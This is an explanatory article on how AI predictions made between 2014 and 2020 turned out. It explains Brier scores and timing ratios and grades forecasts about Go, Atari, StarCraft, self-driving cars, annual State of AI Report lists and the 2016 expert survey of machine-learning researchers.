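# How the AI predictions of 2014–2020 turned out

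## What makes an AI prediction checkable and how it is scored

An AI prediction is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, in the future. People made such predictions before the field had its name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test, which requires a computer to seem human in written conversation, 30% of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) used a database of 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI. Researchers, executives and authors made many more predictions between 2014 and 2020, and many of the deadlines in them have now passed.

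In 2014 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, said he was confident that in less than a year a Tesla would let its driver "go from highway on ramp to highway exit without touching any controls". *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Greenberg and M., gives this as an example of an explicit deadline, and the prediction is much clearer than most. It is a dated prediction, meaning a claim about a stated event with a stated or clearly implied deadline. But its resolution, the judgement after the deadline of whether the event happened, still depends on points that Musk left open, such as whether a hand resting on the wheel counts as touching a control, whether one easy stretch of motorway is enough, and whether ordinary owners must have the software or a test car with a Tesla engineer in it would do.

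Predictions are often hard to score because they describe the event too loosely. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. One from 1977 said that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check. One from 1964 said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached each of those levels in a different decade. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, found the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the data are missing. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found population figures only for other years.

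A missing deadline is worse, because a claim without one can never be shown to be false. Greenberg and M. therefore excluded Musk's remark that 99% of cars will be electric and autonomous "in the future". They kept his 2012 warning that China could not hide its property crisis "for much longer", and inferred a rough deadline from it.

Forecasters often score their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, scores its own and gives a reason for each verdict. It counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partials among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. A partial is something like the right trend with the wrong company. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 57% if they count as half a hit, so the scoring rule for partials changes the result by nine percentage points.

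The question about the test car is whether a prediction concerns capability, meaning what a system can do in a test, or deployment, meaning how widely people use it. A forecast can be right about either one and wrong about the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median guess for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median guess for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Musk's "you'll be able to" reads most naturally as a claim about deployment, since the "you" is a Tesla owner.

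### Brier score, calibration and timing ratio

Where a forecaster gives probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table scores three invented forecasts, first for someone who hedges and then for someone who leans the same way on each but states only 0% or 100%.

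| Invented forecast | Outcome | Hedged probability | Squared gap | Rounded probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats the champion at a board game | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| A robot tidies an unfamiliar kitchen | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| A program's novel wins a literary prize | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.18 | | 0.33 |

Rounding gained a little on two forecasts and lost far more on the third. In general, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

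Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau with this in mind. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that a forecaster who hopes to beat it by forecasting only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". His version adds up the gaps for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, while the modern version runs from 0 to 1. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, against a benchmark of 0.42 for someone who said 30% every time.

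Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 90% likely, about nine in ten of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts at each level of confidence, and the three in the table are far too few. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and know nothing. Greenberg and M. point out that someone who answers every yes-or-no question by flipping a coin, and claims 50% confidence, will be right about half the time. This ignorance shows up in the Brier score, where the coin-flipper never gets below 0.25.

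Both measures need probabilities, which Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters seldom give. When a forecast gives only a date, a more useful measure is the timing ratio, which is the time an event actually took divided by the time predicted. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. If a researcher in 2016 predicts that a machine will do a task in ten years and one does it in 2019, the ratio is 0.3. If an executive promises something in two years and it takes six, the ratio is 3. An event that has not happened yet has only a minimum ratio, which rises every year. For example, a five-year forecast made at the end of 2015 and still unfulfilled at the end of 2026 has a ratio of at least 2.2.

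AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses the inverse of the timing ratio. It compares real events with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, and estimates that the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which corresponds to a timing ratio of roughly 1.5.

### One-sided predictions and easy questions

A one-sided prediction is a claim that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. If someone predicted in 2016 that no household robot would cook dinner before 2025, the prediction would be correct whether robots first did it in 2026, in 2090, or never. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before the given year, so a correct one usually has no timing ratio. A person who makes ten of these claims about ten ambitious technologies, one of which comes early, has a hit rate of 90% without having known when any of the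 other nine would arrive. Assigning each claim a 95% probability would also produce a good-looking Brier score.

Predicting that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date can still be worthwhile. Saying "not before 2020" risked embarrassment when the heads of large companies were promising 2018. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used this form for many of his dates. Such a prediction deserves more credit if many informed people expected the event sooner.

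Any hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that the world's population will be larger than five billion in ten years. Greenberg and M. counted 43 Musk predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that 7 of them (16%) had come true on time. They declined to call that accuracy good or bad in itself, noting that 16% could be excellent if the predictions were hard enough.

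One remedy is to grade the questions by difficulty. *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports work by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, whose team scored forecasts from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Their scale has five levels, from easiest to hardest: what people already generally knew, expert consensus, speculation that follows a trend, forecasts above the trend, and forecasts with no trend to go on. Asimov got about half right, and many of his correct forecasts were detailed and far from obvious. Heinlein got about 35% right, including a forecast that there would be no time travel.

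It also helps to compare a score with a baseline. A random guesser is right half the time on a question with two possible answers and a third of the time on one with three. The State of AI Report rejects the coin flip as a benchmark for its list because most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover within the year. That seems fair, but it makes the 48% hard to interpret. The best comparison is between people who answered the same question at the same time, which surveys and forecasting sites allow but remarks in interviews seldom do.

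### Where the predictions come from

The cleanest evidence is a complete list of predictions that forecasters published before the outcomes were known and did not change afterwards, because nobody can select only the successes or only the failures after seeing the results. The State of AI Report has published such a list every year since 2018. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines probability forecasts. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Some of the questions ran for more than six years.

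Surveys are nearly as good. They reach people who would never have volunteered a date, and most are anonymous. Voluntary statements favour early dates. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains why this happens with human-level AI, meaning AI that does essentially all intellectual tasks as well as people. Someone who expects it within ten years has much more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century. Datasets also leave out some denials. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but omitted Kapor's. AI Impacts puts the gap between the median public statement and the median survey answer at less than a decade.

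Expert surveys have their own bias, because people who expect a field to make progress are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this could make the combined predictions too early by decades. Who replies can also bias the results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested for this among the 2,778 researchers who answered their survey in October 2023.

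Remembered quotations are the worst sample of past forecasts. People repeat a forecast because it failed spectacularly or, less often, because it proved surprisingly accurate, and they have little reason to repeat a cautious guess that was a few years out. Some collections, such as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises*, openly select for failure. Repetition also makes quotations less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of the early forecasts to their sources, found that Minsky had denied saying it and that the same article called Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he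 expected people to keep the advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings.

The famous quotations from Minsky and Simon give a misleading picture of what computer scientists of the period expected. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

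### How forecasters arrive at a date

Hardware extrapolation predicts when AI will gain an ability by projecting the growth of computing power. For example, a forecaster might estimate the computing power of the brain and work out when a thousand dollars will buy as much. Performance extrapolation projects past scores on the same task. If accuracy on a test is 80% and has risen five points a year, it should reach 90% in two years. Analogy bases the prediction on a comparison with something else, such as the brain or the spread of earlier technologies. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, treated AI as the next in a series of revolutions that included farming and industry, and used the timing of the earlier ones to estimate when it would arrive. Expert intuition is a specialist's judgement without an explicit model, such as a researcher's answer of "about twenty years" to a survey.

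In practice, forecasters combine these methods. Armstrong and colleagues note that a hardware date still depends on expert intuition, because someone has to judge how much computing power is enough, and a growth curve doesn't show that. They also distinguish "grind", where more work and money reliably bring the goal closer, from "insight", where someone must have a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, but it is unclear how anyone would predict an insight, such as the one needed to prove their example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

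Confusing how a person reasoned with who the person is has produced one well-known false result. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' timelines for AI looked no different from those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeated it. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the finding to a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala took to mark experts actually marked predictions that rested on expert authority, one of eight codes for the method behind a prediction. Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the same predictions by the forecaster's field, 54% of those from researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level systems, gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI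 researchers.

An executive's date may be a target to hurry the engineers or a sales pitch rather than an estimate. Greenberg and M. consider this defence of Musk but reject it because he wrote in 2024 that he aims for dates with an even chance of being met. Without such a statement, a missed date is weak evidence about the speaker's judgement, though it still misled anyone who planned around it.

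### AI in 2014, 2020 and December 2026

In 2014 programs could label the objects in a photograph and transcribe clear speech, but Armstrong and colleagues could still write that nobody had completed the tasks in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name. Those tasks included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. By 2020 programs had beaten the best human players at Go, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs on request, though it often made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In December 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and over a billion people use AI.

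## Short-range forecasts of research results: Go, Atari and annual lists

In early 2014 the best programs for the board game Go still needed a head start against professionals, in the form of extra stones on the board before play began. That March Crazy Stone, a program by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone start. Alan Levinovitz, who covered the match for *Wired* in *The Mystery of Go* (May 2014), asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

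The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same figure two months later in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he extrapolated it from a trend, whereas Coulom had relied on expert intuition and hedged with a "maybe". By 2012 the Zen family of programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the grade of a very strong amateur, and Go programs had recently been gaining about one dan a year. Bostrom wrote that if this continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade.

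AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, which Google had bought in January 2014, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. The match with Lee came 22 months after Coulom's forecast and 20 months after Bostrom's, which gives timing ratios of 0.18 and 0.17. Bostrom's forecast was still too long under other readings. Because Go has no single world champion, a strict reader could count to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. That makes Bostrom's ratio 0.28. If his decade began in 2012, the year of his figure for Zen, the match with Lee gives a ratio of about 0.4.

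The programs behind Bostrom's trend used Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom had helped to invent. To judge a move, such a program plays thousands of partly random games from that move, counts the wins, and then plays more games from the moves that have done well. Faster computers and better rules of thumb for the random games steadily improved the programs. But random games are a poor guide to positions that a professional can judge at a glance.

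AlphaGo kept the search and added neural networks, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself, so that it learned to win and not just to imitate. They used positions from self-play to train a "value network", which estimates who will win. In a match, the policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves, and the value network helped to judge positions without playing every game to the end.

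Computing power explains part of the jump, since the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. But a version on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other leading programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, so the networks probably mattered more than the extra hardware. DeepMind also put about twenty people on a problem that mostly a few academics and hobbyists had worked on. Extrapolating from past ratings means assuming that methods and effort will stay the same, and in Go both changed within months. In December 2014, when both forecasts were already in print, two research groups published networks that chose strong moves without any search.

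### Brundage's Atari curves

Extending a trend worked better on old Atari video games, where the forecasts ran for a year or less. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, graded a set of predictions that he had published with probabilities a year earlier. Researchers used several dozen Atari games to test whether one learning method could master many different tasks, with a fresh copy of the program learning each game. They put every game on the same scale:

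score = 100 × (program's points − random play) / (professional tester's points − random play)

Random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. A median of 200% means that on half the games, the program beat random play by at least twice as much as the tester did.

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best published mean and median scores over time and extended each series with both a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the best median would be about 190–250% by the end of the year, if progress was "fairly predictable". Two DeepMind papers then reported medians near the bottom and top of that range. In his later review, however, he put the best median of 2016 at about 150% for a method that used the same settings on every game, and about 250% for one with settings tuned for each game. By those figures, the forecast succeeded only if the tuned result counts.

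He extended the curves again to forecast the end of 2017. He gave an 80% probability to a median score between 300% and 500%, a range that covered both linear and moderate exponential growth. He gave 60% to the upper half of that range, which required exponential growth. The table lists these forecasts with the others he scored.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
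|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score is 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score is 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| A program scores over 120% on the game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Mean and median exceed 120% on Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes | 60% | True | 0.16 |
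| A "really impressive" result in transfer learning (using skills from one task on another) | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Programs beat the average human on most speech-recognition tests | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| A top-three program in the annual StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| A program matches A3C, a 2016 system, on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

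The squared gaps add up to 2.32, and dividing by eleven gives a Brier score of 0.21. Brundage reports 0.22. His printed formula has a twelfth term, (0.6 − 0)², for a side forecast that two particular techniques would contribute to the transfer-learning result. He says this forecast does not count because it depended on the main forecast coming true, but he left it in the sum. Both scores are only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

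His stated probabilities average 70%, and seven of the eleven forecasts (64%) came true, so his overall confidence was not far off. But he could not tell the likelier forecasts from the rest. Three of the five forecasts at 60% came true and only one of the three at 70%, though these samples are tiny.

The three forecasts Brundage read off the score curves average 0.12, and the other eight average 0.25. Without the near-certain forecast about human-level AI, the remaining seven average 0.28, worse than a coin flip. Brundage concluded that his quantitative trends had done better than his gut feelings or the opinions of a few experts.

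But the three successes are closely correlated, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. Any median between 400% and 500% makes both median forecasts true, and a method that raises the median will usually raise the mean too. Both median forecasts also depended on a single system, Ape-X, which scored 434%. Ape-X runs many copies of a game at once and sends the most useful experiences to a central learner, so it used far more computing power and far more play than earlier systems. The best median Brundage could find at roughly the 2016 level of resources was 223%, from the Rainbow system. The high mean scores came from work that used 300 million frames of play per game, rather than the usual 100 or 200 million.

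Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped grade the forecasts, thought none of the three would have come true if computing power had been held equal. If all three had failed, the overall Brier score would have been 0.30. Brundage had set no limit on computing power, so the forecasts were correct as written. They predicted the best score a laboratory would publish, which depends on budgets as well as ideas, so anyone who read them as forecasts of better algorithms would have expected too much.

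### How Brundage explained his errors

All four false forecasts overestimated progress. Brundage noted that this was partly due to the form of the forecasts, since faster progress than expected cannot make a forecast such as "over 120%" false. He still took the pattern as a reason to lower his expectations a little, though he preferred to err on the high side because he thought underestimating AI was more dangerous.

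Brundage attributed his errors on speech and Montezuma's Revenge to relying on a few optimistic experts. He spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expected fast progress, and he resolved to seek out more sceptics. Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. A 2016 system had passed 120% in one run but could not do it reliably. In October 2018 a team at OpenAI published a program that averaged over 8,000 points, against about 4,750 for a human expert. The forecast milestone therefore took 22 months to arrive rather than the 12 Brundage had allowed, a timing ratio of 1.8.

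Speech recognition took longer. Programs beat people on some tests in 2017, but they still did poorly with noise, accents and several people talking at once. Brundage suspected that the datasets were too small, at about 20,000 hours of transcribed speech, and that a fair trial might need a few hundred thousand. That suspicion has held up better than his forecast, since OpenAI's Whisper, which came close to professional transcribers in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours.

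He wrongly took the popularity of transfer learning as a sign that it would soon yield results. He later observed that problems also attract many researchers because they are difficult. He did best in the areas he knew well, such as Atari.

Several verdicts needed judgement even though Brundage had tried to write forecasts that anyone could check. A deep-learning program came fourth in the StarCraft contest, and others made progress on parts of the game, so a looser reading of his heading, "StarCraft progress via deep learning", would have made that forecast true. For the forecast about learning from 5% of the data, he and Bellemare had to estimate points from a printed graph and could not easily tell how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which put the result just short of the target, then calculated that the figure was closer to a billion and changed his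 answer to yes.

### StarCraft and Alexander's list for 2023

In January 2017 Brundage also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional at StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, by the end of 2018. He thought that existing methods and more hardware might be enough, but that the game might equally need a major breakthrough. The forecast became a bet, which was still open when he wrote his review. On 19 December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0, after an earlier 5–0 win over his teammate Dario Wünsch. DeepMind did not announce the matches until 24 January 2019, after the deadline, but on the wording of the forecast Brundage's side of the bet was right. The outcome makes almost no difference to his Brier score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

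The blogger Scott Alexander gave a 70% probability to a similar event with a much later deadline. Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018) contains his forecasts on many subjects, including seven numbered items on AI, to be graded on 15 February 2023. Within days another blogger gave probabilities for the same items. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) compares the results after Alexander had graded his own.

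| By February 2023 | Alexander | Bayesian Investor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can order a ride in a driverless car somewhere in the US | 80% | 80% | True |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | False |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | False |
| The average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | False |
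| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | 70% | True |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, still exists | 80% | 90% | True |

With these outcomes, Alexander's Brier score is 0.06 and Bayesian Investor's is 0.17. Nearly all of the difference comes from the items on trucks and cars for sale, where Bayesian Investor admits doing "much worse". The table omits the seventh item, whether the risk from AI would feel more widely accepted, because it concerns a feeling. Alexander gave 50% to "more", 40% to "the same" and 10% to "less".

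Two of the verdicts depend on what the words mean. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, which settles the first item. Such a success could still be narrow. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) describes three driverless rides in one evening in San Francisco with Cruise, whose service ran only on nights with good weather, from about 10:30pm to 5am, and avoided the crowded districts.

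Whether the StarCraft item came true depends on how the word "top" is read. Komincz was a strong professional but not the world's best, the matches used one map and one of the game's three races, and AlphaStar could view the whole visible map at once, while people must move a camera. Komincz won a later live game against a version that had to move the camera. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress*, which covers machine-learning researchers' game forecasts, also revised its opinion on StarCraft after readers' comments. If Alexander's item is strictly marked false, the Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.24, and Alexander stays ahead.

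A score of 0.06 is very good, but the questions were not especially hard. Three of the six were about whether self-driving vehicles would spread quickly, so anyone who generally doubted that would have done well on all three. Alexander also correctly predicted, in prose, that there would be no "Truckpocalypse" and no obvious large-scale unemployment from technology before 2023. The rival forecaster, Bayesian Investor, had given 70% to a recession with US unemployment above 6%, and expected about half of those who commented on the causes to blame technology. Unemployment passed 6% in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Bayesian Investor concedes having been "very wrong" about the cause.

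Alexander's boldest passage, on Slate Star Codex, gives no probabilities. It predicted that AI would produce a series of spectacular achievements and that everyone would dismiss them. If AI could produce images and even stories on request, for example, people would agree that this was nothing like real art. By early 2023 the first part had come true with image generators and ChatGPT. Many people did dismiss them, but many others changed their minds about AI, so the prediction about "everyone" was wrong. Bayesian Investor had instead expected sceptics to focus on the programs' silly mistakes, which describes much of the early criticism of ChatGPT fairly well.

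### The State of AI Report's forecasts of 2018–2020

In 2018, the State of AI Report also predicted a StarCraft breakthrough within a year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists all its past forecasts with the grades its authors gave them. The 22 forecasts from the first three years are shortened below, and each covers roughly the twelve months after it was made.

| Year | Forecast | Grade |
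|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A laboratory in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit |
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough in learning to play StarCraft | Hit |
| 2018 | Deep learning stays dominant, with no major alternatives | Partial |
| 2018 | The first drug discovered with machine learning does well in trials | Miss |
| 2018 | US and Chinese technology companies spend over $5 billion on European machine-learning companies | Miss |
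| 2018 | The government of a developed country blocks a US or Chinese purchase of a leading machine-learning company | Miss |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss |
| 2018 | A major research institution withholds key work because of geopolitical concerns | Hit |
| 2019 | New start-ups using recent language research raise over $100 million | Hit |
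| 2019 | No self-driving company drives more than 15 million miles in 2019 | Hit |
| 2019 | A large company outside the technology giants adopts privacy-preserving machine learning | Hit |
| 2019 | Universities create undergraduate degrees in AI | Hit |
| 2019 | A Google breakthrough in quantum computing prompts at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning | Partial |
| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Miss |
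| 2020 | The first model with 10 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) appears | Hit |
| 2020 | Attention-based networks, until then used mainly for language, achieve the best results in computer vision | Hit |
| 2020 | A major corporate AI laboratory shuts down | Partial |
| 2020 | Chinese and European defence AI start-ups raise over $100 million | Miss |
| 2020 | A leading AI drug-discovery start-up goes public or sells for over $1 billion | Hit |
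| 2020 | DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in structural biology and drug discovery beyond AlphaFold | Hit |
| 2020 | Facebook makes a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality with 3D vision | Miss |
| 2020 | The chipmaker Nvidia does not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Hit |

That makes 12 hits, 3 partials and 7 misses, a hit rate of 55%, or 61% if partials count as half. Both figures are slightly above those for the whole series. Three of the hits look generously graded. The institutions that "went dark" were MIRI, which stopped publishing most new research by default, and OpenAI, which at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. MIRI feared speeding up dangerous AI and OpenAI feared misuse such as automated spam, so neither institution's reason fits the condition about geopolitics. The 10-trillion-parameter model counted as a hit because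 Microsoft "demonstrated training" at up to 32 trillion parameters, which is weaker evidence than a finished model would be. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a great advance in structural biology but had not yet led to a great advance in drug discovery. If a stricter grader marks these three as partials, the hit rate falls to 41%, or 55% with half credit.

Other correct forecasts were easy to make. When Nvidia announced the Arm deal in September 2020, it expected closing to take about 18 months, so a forecast that the deal would not close within a year was very likely to be right. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, so the forecast was right about the final result too, but that doesn't count toward the one-year grade. The self-driving forecast was also correct by a wide margin, since the largest mileage the State of AI Report cites for 2019, Waymo's 1.45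 million, is a tenth of the threshold.

The forecast about vision deserves more credit. Within weeks, Google researchers published the Vision Transformer, which matched or beat the leading image classifiers of the older design. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* calls this probably the report's most consequential correct forecast. Most leading AI systems, for images as well as text, now use the same kind of network.

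Forecasts by informed outsiders give some indication of how hard the 2020 predictions were. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) drew forecasts from 31 people between 10 November and the end of that year. Their median was 4 of the 8, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3 to just under 5. Five were judged true, only slightly more than the forecasters expected. The State of AI Report describes most of its predictions as unlikely events, but these forecasters expected about half of the 2020 list to come true. They did have the advantage of answering a few weeks late, when the vision result was already public.

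According to the State of AI Report, most of its misses were wrong about timing, not direction. The 2018 chip forecast fits this, because chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. So does the defence forecast of October 2020, since the German start-up Helsing alone raised about €100 million in November 2021, a month after the deadline. But almost any plausible forecast can look right in direction if the grader waits long enough. The report also found that its forecasts about technology and the companies that build it were more accurate than those about deals and governments. Across the lists from 2018 to 2024, counting partly correct forecasts as half, industry forecasts scored 75% and research forecasts 63%, while geopolitics and investment each scored 38%.

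### Chace's list for 2017

Calum Chace, who writes books about AI and its effects on the economy, had less success with twelve forecasts for 2017. In *Robodamus*, he calls the result "a bit rubbish" and counts five out of twelve. The marks he states add up to four. He gives one point each for impressive results from networks that learn without labelled examples, the growth of voice assistants, and virtual-reality headsets remaining too heavy for long gaming sessions, and half a point each for machines matching people at more skills and chief executives embracing AI. The fifth point must come from his forecasts on self-driving vehicles and internet-connected devices, which he doesn't explicitly mark.

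Chace gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score, and most items combine several claims. In one, he predicted that researchers would demonstrate computer models of very small animals' brains and that prominent researchers would expect human-level AI within a few decades. He gave himself no points for it, but a more lenient grader could have given him half a point, because some leading researchers already held the views described in the second half.

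Chace's clearest failures were about how quickly society would respond. He expected multinational organisations to replace their translators with AI, more and more people to accept that mass unemployment was coming, and machines to greatly reduce fake news, and he scored zero on all three. He also made the same mistake as Brundage in expecting programs to match people at recognising speech in noisy places by the end of 2017.

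## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, ten years on

Less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues began asking machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at the mobile game Angry Birds and proving new theorems. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016 (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The survey is best known for its forecasts of human-level AI, but the forecasts for narrow tasks are easier to check, and Grace and colleagues hoped that they would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

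The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. The forecasts are therefore hard to score, because a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried. The forecasts also have a year's leeway, since a task that a laboratory does within a year after a deadline was probably feasible at the deadline.

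Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, in one of two forms. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, the median answers were 2, 7 and 15 years in the first form and 25%, 50% and 90% in the second. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the medians for every task in both forms. Between 24 and 52 people answered about each task, split between the two forms, so a typical median is based on about 20 answers.

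### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the first form of the question in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the one-year grace period, he checked which tasks had been feasible five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

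To find out whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, Levermore moved all their dates by the same factor and scored them again. He also shuffled the forecasts, so that each milestone got another milestone's dates.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 |
| All dates 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
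| All dates 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The original dates did best, which Levermore took as a reason to trust the researchers' other forecasts slightly more. The comparison with the shuffled forecasts suggested that the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first. But he shuffled the forecasts only once and got an unlucky draw. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the shuffled forecasts would score about 0.27.

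Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to happen, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, close to the researchers' 0.21. The researchers were about right on the number of milestones, but their knowledge of individual tasks barely improved their score.

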